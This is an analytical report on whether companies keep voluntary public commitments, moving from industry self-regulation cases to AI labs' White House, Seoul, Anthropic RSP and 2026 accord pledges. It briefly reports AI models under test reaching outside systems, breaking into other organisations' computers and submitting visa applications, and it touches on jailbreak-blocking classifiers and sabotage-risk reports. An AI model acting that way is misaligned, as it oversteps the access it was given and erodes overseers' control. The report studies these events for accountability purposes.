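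| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 2030 and 2050 | Lending is measurable, influence on borrowers much less so | Mostly the banks' own reports | Removal for failing to report | Lost business if rivals kept lending | No detectable change in members' lending, and closure in 2025 |
| Cage-free eggs | A date for each company | Share of eggs bought | Campaigners who named companies | Bad publicity, and legal penalties in some places | Dearer eggs, usually a small part of the budget | 92% of pledges due by 2024 fulfilled, by the campaigners' count |
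| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Continuous | Compliance with the law | Government inspectors | Legal penalties | Varied by facility | More follow-through under heavy inspection, less from poor compliers |

A deadline was not enough on its own. Every emissions target for 2020 had one, and almost a third disappeared anyway. A deadline seems to have helped when someone outside the company tracked it and was prepared to publicise the result, as the egg campaigners did. Monitoring also has to cover the right thing. Responsible Care's auditors visited hundreds of plants, but they checked management systems, not the pollution the public cared about.

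The evidence on penalties is harder to interpret. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The association could turn to a government regulator, and twice showed it an assessment of a member. In one of these cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Short and Toffel's finding about threats is compatible with this, because a company can know that inspectors may punish it later without having been threatened into making its promise.

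Cost may explain as much as any of these features. Eggs are a minor expense for a hotel chain, while an oil producer might have to change its whole business to cut its emissions sharply. Campaigners might have had much less success with oil companies than with hotels, even if they had tracked both as closely.

Five cases are too few to establish which feature matters most. If each of the five features were either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Cage-free pledges had clear dates, a simple measure, determined monitors and a modest cost, so their success does not show which of these a promise needs. The selection is also uneven, because researchers study promises that leave data and campaigners are more likely to publicise a count that shows progress.

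The results also measure different things. The figures for eggs and emissions targets show how many companies reported doing what they had promised, without a comparison group. The studies of chemical plants and banks compared changes at companies that made a promise with changes at companies that did not, which is a much harder test to pass. The egg pledges might look less impressive if they were tested the same way.

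The cases show that public promises do not always bind companies, though the fall in chemical accidents suggests that promises sometimes matter. The cases also give some reason to expect little from a promise that is vague, expensive and unmonitored. They provide less evidence about a promise to stop selling an important product while competitors carry on. The banks came closest to that situation, because a rival could make any loan they refused. They disbanded their alliance five years before the first major deadline.

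## Have AI companies done what they publicly promised?

AI companies have made safety pledges for only a few years, but several should already have been met. The most thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. On average, the companies' public documents showed that they had met 52 percent of the items on the researchers' list. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

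### How a company earned a point

The White House text mixes specific acts with general aims, so Wang and colleagues divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. A company got 1 point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met, and 0 otherwise. Its score is the share of the 30 points it earned.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

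One indicator measures whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed because they include trust and safety assessments in their launch preparations and let these teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, failed. A company whose safety team could cancel any launch would also have failed if it had never disclosed this publicly.

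### Where companies did well and badly

Results varied widely from one indicator to the next.

| What the company promised to do | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Test its model for every type of risk that the commitments list | 2 |
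| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its model could do, which is also a way to advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for testing every listed risk and for sharing information with the government. They earned the information-sharing points through agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models.

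Companies scored highest, with an average of 92 percent, on labelling AI-made sound and images. But many got full marks because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each. Protecting weights matters because a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

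Some of the zeros may be misleading. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Other companies on the list largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly applies to them. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, so companies can disclose something useful.

Companies averaged 34 percent on bug bounties, the rewards they pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy explains these low scores less well, because a bounty is of little use unless outsiders know about it.

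### Early and late signers

Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent. The eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent, though their individual scores in the paper average 43 percent. Apple, which signed later, had only about five months between signing and the end of the study period, but both earlier groups had more than 15, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, much of those companies' compliance may not have required them to change what they did.

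Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, predicts the scores better than the date of signing. Six of the seven companies that signed in July were members, and they had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 37 percent, the same as several companies that signed in September.

The Forum has published technical reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members include some of the richest companies in the industry, which can afford more safety work and more staff to write about it.

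### What the scores can't show

The study measured public disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company that kept seven of the eight commitments in secret would have failed on most of the list, even though only the eighth required companies to publish anything.

A company can also get a high score for weak practice. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, judged that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he pointed out that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Yet OpenAI earned full marks for bounties in the study. It may have improved its programme by the end of 2024, or the researchers may have applied a lower standard than Stein-Perlman did.

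OpenAI also earned every point for red-teaming. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI had rushed its internal tests into one week. Rushed tests score the same as careful ones when a rubric covers only whether a company tests its models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they scored generously where the wording was vague. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

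The study also cannot show whether the pledge caused any of this conduct. It scored each company only once, so there is no earlier score for comparison, and it did not score companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way to check them, such as a public report after six months on what each company did. They hope this would clarify whether the pledge changed companies' conduct. Such reports would help, but companies would be tempted to credit the pledge with things they had already planned.

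### The deadline set in Seoul

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. This promise is much easier to check, because we only need to see whether each company published a framework by then.

Nine of the original sixteen signatories had published a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already done so before the Seoul summit began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the deadline. This timing suggests that the deadline affected at least when those three published, although they might have released similar documents later without it.

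xAI met the deadline only in part. On 10 February it published a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that date too and did not publish the finished framework until August 2025.

The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of them was among the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks. They may still have published documents that METR left out because it did not consider them comparable. The twelve included Nvidia and Magic, which joined the commitments after the summit.

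The Seoul text committed companies to publish their frameworks on time, and also not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Yet some of the frameworks that METR compared contain no conditions for halting release or development. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a framework that omitted the most demanding part of its promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

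In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company's total use later grew to 200 units a year, those 5 units would be only 2.5 percent. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could give the team very little at first and still say that it would catch up.

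Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had much more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. That summer, Altman described the promise as a commitment to give at least 20 percent of computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original promise was for research on a problem that no product yet posed, but "safety efforts" could include routine tests that OpenAI would have had to run anyway on products it was about to sell.

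The original four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still supply the full amount. But the accounts from 2024 give good reason to think it was falling well behind, and Altman's new wording made the promise easier to meet. To check either version, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had and how much it used for the work. Altman gave neither figure, so stating an exact percentage did little to help them check the promise.

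### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is mostly about who checks a company's work. It sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
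2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems.

Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, so their earlier record is available.

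| Company | Who signed the accord | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | 83% |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 80% |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | 77% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 67% |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | 50% |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Did not sign |

The accord carries no penalty, but Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies had their own reasons to comply. Scribner and colleagues reported that he said "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be "policing each other". It is plausible that the companies are at stake, since a serious accident could ruin one, but that was true before the accord. To police each other, companies need to know what their rivals are doing, and under the accord each company's auditors report to its own board. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to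 set standards, which may give them some view of one another's work.

Companies also had other reasons to tighten their controls. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team like the one the accord describes might have pressed those warnings harder, but only if executives had to listen to it.

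The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

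According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so it is hard to argue that the accord displaced a law that was about to pass.

### What the signatories have done since

In early October, Trump set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first "action" followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The incident looks like the kind of unintended access that the accord asks companies to prevent, but the accord had no deadlines at that point, so it did not show that Anthropic had missed one.

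All six companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed on the same deadlines. Stan reports that each company must form a team, hire an auditor and, by 31 December, announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. These shared deadlines do not show how much progress any one company has made.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates for some of its steps and providing for an outside check, which the earlier commitments lacked. In 2024, Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The accord provides for external assessments, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the four steps do not require the companies to publish the findings.

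The order of the deadlines is another problem. Companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Companies also set those standards themselves, so one could choose a low standard, pass its audit and comply fully with the accord without making its models much safer, as chemical companies could pass Responsible Care audits without cutting their pollution.

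## What became of the promises to pause AI development?

Under the White House accord, companies should check their models and fix what goes wrong, but none of its dated steps is a promise to stop work. Anthropic had made such a promise three years earlier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. It dropped the promise in February 2026, without ever having had to pause under it.

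### The promise of 2023

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR presented such policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient" to contain the risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Pausing scaling meant that it would stop training more powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of what happened next, quotes the passage.

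Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would need. It had therefore promised to stop if it failed to meet standards it had not written. The promise still earned goodwill. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the company "for making good commitments".

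*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a narrow exception in the 2023 policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

### How the exception grew

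Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. But under its competitor clause, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if any other leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate AI.

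Anthropic also loosened smaller requirements. It once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its page of policy updates (2026). Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited much the same promise in 2023 when he defended the policy against a critic.

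In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by employees. That explanation is reasonable, but the change made the policy easier to comply with.

### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

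If a model could greatly help a team of experts create a biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry do much more, by making a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm. This would probably require security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

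Promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they mainly concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The table compares what each version would require if Anthropic had such a model and its safeguards were not ready.

| Rivals' position | 2023 policy | October 2024 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Pause | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
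| Close, all with strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Close, some with weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Unclear | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

The new promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so they lapse when rivals' position is unclear. Anthropic expects to often lack such evidence, and this may be the usual situation because companies keep unreleased models secret. One careless rival is also enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

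Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed to hold back. This is slightly too strong, since Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, though only for as long as it keeps that lead.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and making models behave as intended. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it cannot reach them.

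By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps are easy to confirm, but neither shows that the models became safer.

### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, but none restored the pause commitment. The first revision, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Neither statement requires Anthropic to pause, since any company is free to do so and Anthropic could keep its word by considering a pause and then deciding against it.

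Another revision strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and approve the reviewers the company chooses.

The July revision narrowed the definition of a highly capable model, on which the promises to delay depend. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5, but AI tools doubled the pace and brought it back to 10. Anthropic would not treat this as the dramatic acceleration that crosses the threshold, because it reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The model would still count as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

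### Why Anthropic changed course

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action.

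Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, as American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

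Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives the fullest defence of the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted such policies to push companies into building safeguards, to give regulators tested practices, and to create agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thinks rigid commitments can do harm when the people who write them guess wrong about the future, because staff may follow the letter of a bad rule or neglect more useful work. He worries, for example, that Anthropic underinvested in ordinary security because it focused on protecting model weights. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting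 the business so much that the effect would be similar. He does not rule out a pause by one company, but he thinks it would probably look like a false alarm.

These arguments explain why Anthropic gave up the old promise better than they explain why it put so little in its place. Williams and Freund point out that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend on what rivals did. They add that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

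### When admitting danger is expensive

Karnofsky also believed that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessments of risk. Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Ambiguous tests make such a declaration easier to avoid, because managers can sincerely choose the more convenient reading. A strict pause commitment could therefore leave the public less informed about a danger.

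Events in early 2026 show how this could happen, but do not prove that it did. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

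Anthropic found that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, which would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. But it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had also activated ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its model at the time required them, and it said they came at a reasonable cost. A company would be much more tempted to deny that a model had crossed a threshold if crossing it meant pausing for several years.

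Version 3.0 weakens this incentive by removing most of the penalty, but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, so it has a reason to conclude that a rival is close behind. An independent judge could reduce the problem under either policy, but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the danger from other companies' models is a major part of their case for going ahead.

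### How firm had the promise sounded?

Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and he thinks the company should bear the consequences of breaking it. He does not think Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change in advance.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In 2023 Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now replied that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them. Habryka answered that the real condition was whether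 Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they did not.

Some Anthropic staff accept part of the criticism. Drake Thomas said that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were, and called this poor judgement. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal suggested an exception for cautious developers whose rivals raced ahead. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

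Karnofsky is right that the policy was always open to revision, but outsiders had good reason to think Anthropic was promising more than to follow it until the company changed its mind. The 2023 exception covered far less than ordinary competition, and at least one senior researcher had cited the pause conditions to rebuke a sceptic.

In an analysis published with the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund described their first reaction as "rather negative", because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would also have alerted the public in a way that a written risk assessment will not. They became more favourable after studying the policy more closely, mainly because the Roadmap and the new published risk assessments make Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on the company's own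 reporting. They worried less than others about the lost pause commitment, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its competitor clause, or drop the promise and explain why, and they preferred the last option because it was more honest.

They also welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are better and Anthropic could adopt them at similar cost, although it would not necessarily delay a release to do so. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

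### What rivals' policies allow

OpenAI had already given itself room in April 2025 to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the conditions. OpenAI can make such a change if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase and it publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developers' and justify that claim. The requirement to be more protective sets a minimum, but a very low one if the rival has almost no safeguards.

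In its earlier framework, Meta promised to stop development at the "critical" level of risk. Under the April 2026 version, a model can count as critical if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" seems to act as a competitor clause, because a model would not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already made possible. The separate test for dangers during development does not use that word.

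Google DeepMind releases a model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executives. It is also unclear how much risk is "acceptable", and a company could justify its answer by pointing to what its rivals are doing. One of the index's reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy.

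Google DeepMind and Meta published these versions within two months of Anthropic's rewrite, which fits Williams and Freund's worry. But OpenAI's clause came ten months before that rewrite, and competition may have pushed all four companies in the same direction.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they supported being able to pause AI development. According to the institute, they would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

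### The Summer 2026 safety index

The institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

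| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute urges Anthropic to reverse the change.

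Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly reflect the institute's policy views. Its finding about Anthropic is easier to trust, because anyone can compare the old and new texts and Karnofsky himself calls the move away from pausing the biggest change.

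### What still bound Anthropic, and what the change cost

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards in version 3.0 of its policy, and it promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals did. It also retained several procedural promises. Staff can report violations anonymously, an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures, and Anthropic must publish and record every change to the policy. It addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents. Version 3.0 removed promises about future models, which would have been the hardest to keep.

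The old policy may also have constrained Anthropic while staff prepared its replacement. Thomas says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, thirteen months before it took effect. Anthropic activated ASL-3 during that time, and might have built weaker safeguards if it had been able to drop its commitments immediately. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to misuse without something very much like the policy, which supports the optimists. But the replacement may have taken that long simply because it was a complicated document to write.

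After the revision, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, and Time reported that it had dropped the central pledge of its main safety policy. Some people who follow the company closely said they would no longer trust its promises. Mowshowitz wrote a long account of the reaction but did not identify any customer, investor or employee whom Anthropic lost over the change. The company's overall grade in the index was C+ both before and after the revision, and it still ranked first. By the reasoning in the earlier example of keeping, breaking or rewriting a promise, the criticism harmed Anthropic less than a pause that might have lasted years would have.

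Lost trust could hurt Anthropic more later, if it needs rivals or governments to believe a new promise. Habryka objected when Thomas described the company as "committed" to parts of version 3.0, and suggested "intending" instead.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about whether companies should face public anger simply for revising a promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, because a company that fears any revision will keep bad rules or promise very little. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise, so a company that can revise its promise without it has made no commitment. He predicts that Anthropic will keep finding reasons to go ahead, and says he will publicly admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

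## When have AI companies kept a commitment that cost them something?

AI companies have sometimes given up money or time for safety, although Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had to pause. Anthropic built safeguards that its policy called for, and later accepted losing military business to keep limits on how its model Claude could be used. OpenAI interrupted major training runs and held back a model that was almost ready for release. Each case shows a commitment constraining a company only if a published rule came before the decision and changed it.

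### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the company's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and presented its decision to apply them as a precaution that the policy allowed. On a strict reading, however, the policy may have required them because Anthropic was uncertain, so it is unclear whether the company was following the policy or going beyond it.

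Some of the new safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They target long, detailed help with a weapon, not single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company also paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that repeatedly get around the safeguards.

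Anthropic also protected the model's weights from theft with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to them. It began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If, hypothetically, the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 20 could leave each day, a thief would need 50 days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

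Anthropic did not publish what this cost. It expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and sometimes block legitimate questions, and it later called the overall cost reasonable. The company kept its promise at some cost, but the case is fairly weak evidence of what it would do if keeping a promise threatened its business.

In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and that it had developed the classifiers to comply. The timing supports this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare the safeguards when its latest model did not yet require them. A written standard gives staff a reason to start early, because they know what a more capable model will need.

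However, Anthropic made this claim in the same announcement where it defended dropping much of the old policy, so it had an interest in showing that the policy had done some good. The danger alone might also have led a careful company to add protections, even if it had never promised to. *Time* reported that evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

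OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, a month after Anthropic, and some companies built similar classifiers. Perhaps any leading developer would have done the same, but OpenAI had its own framework, so the comparison does not show what a company without one would have done.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic was more clearly harmed in its dispute with the American military, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic would not drop its demand, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems.

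Anthropic's published usage policy had long barred customers from using Claude to design or use weapons, or for domestic surveillance. In 2024 the company announced that it might make exceptions for selected government agencies, such as allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept those two bans. Its demands in 2026 were narrower, covering only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Because Anthropic had already shown that it was willing to adjust its terms for governments, its refusal to go further is more informative.

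The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

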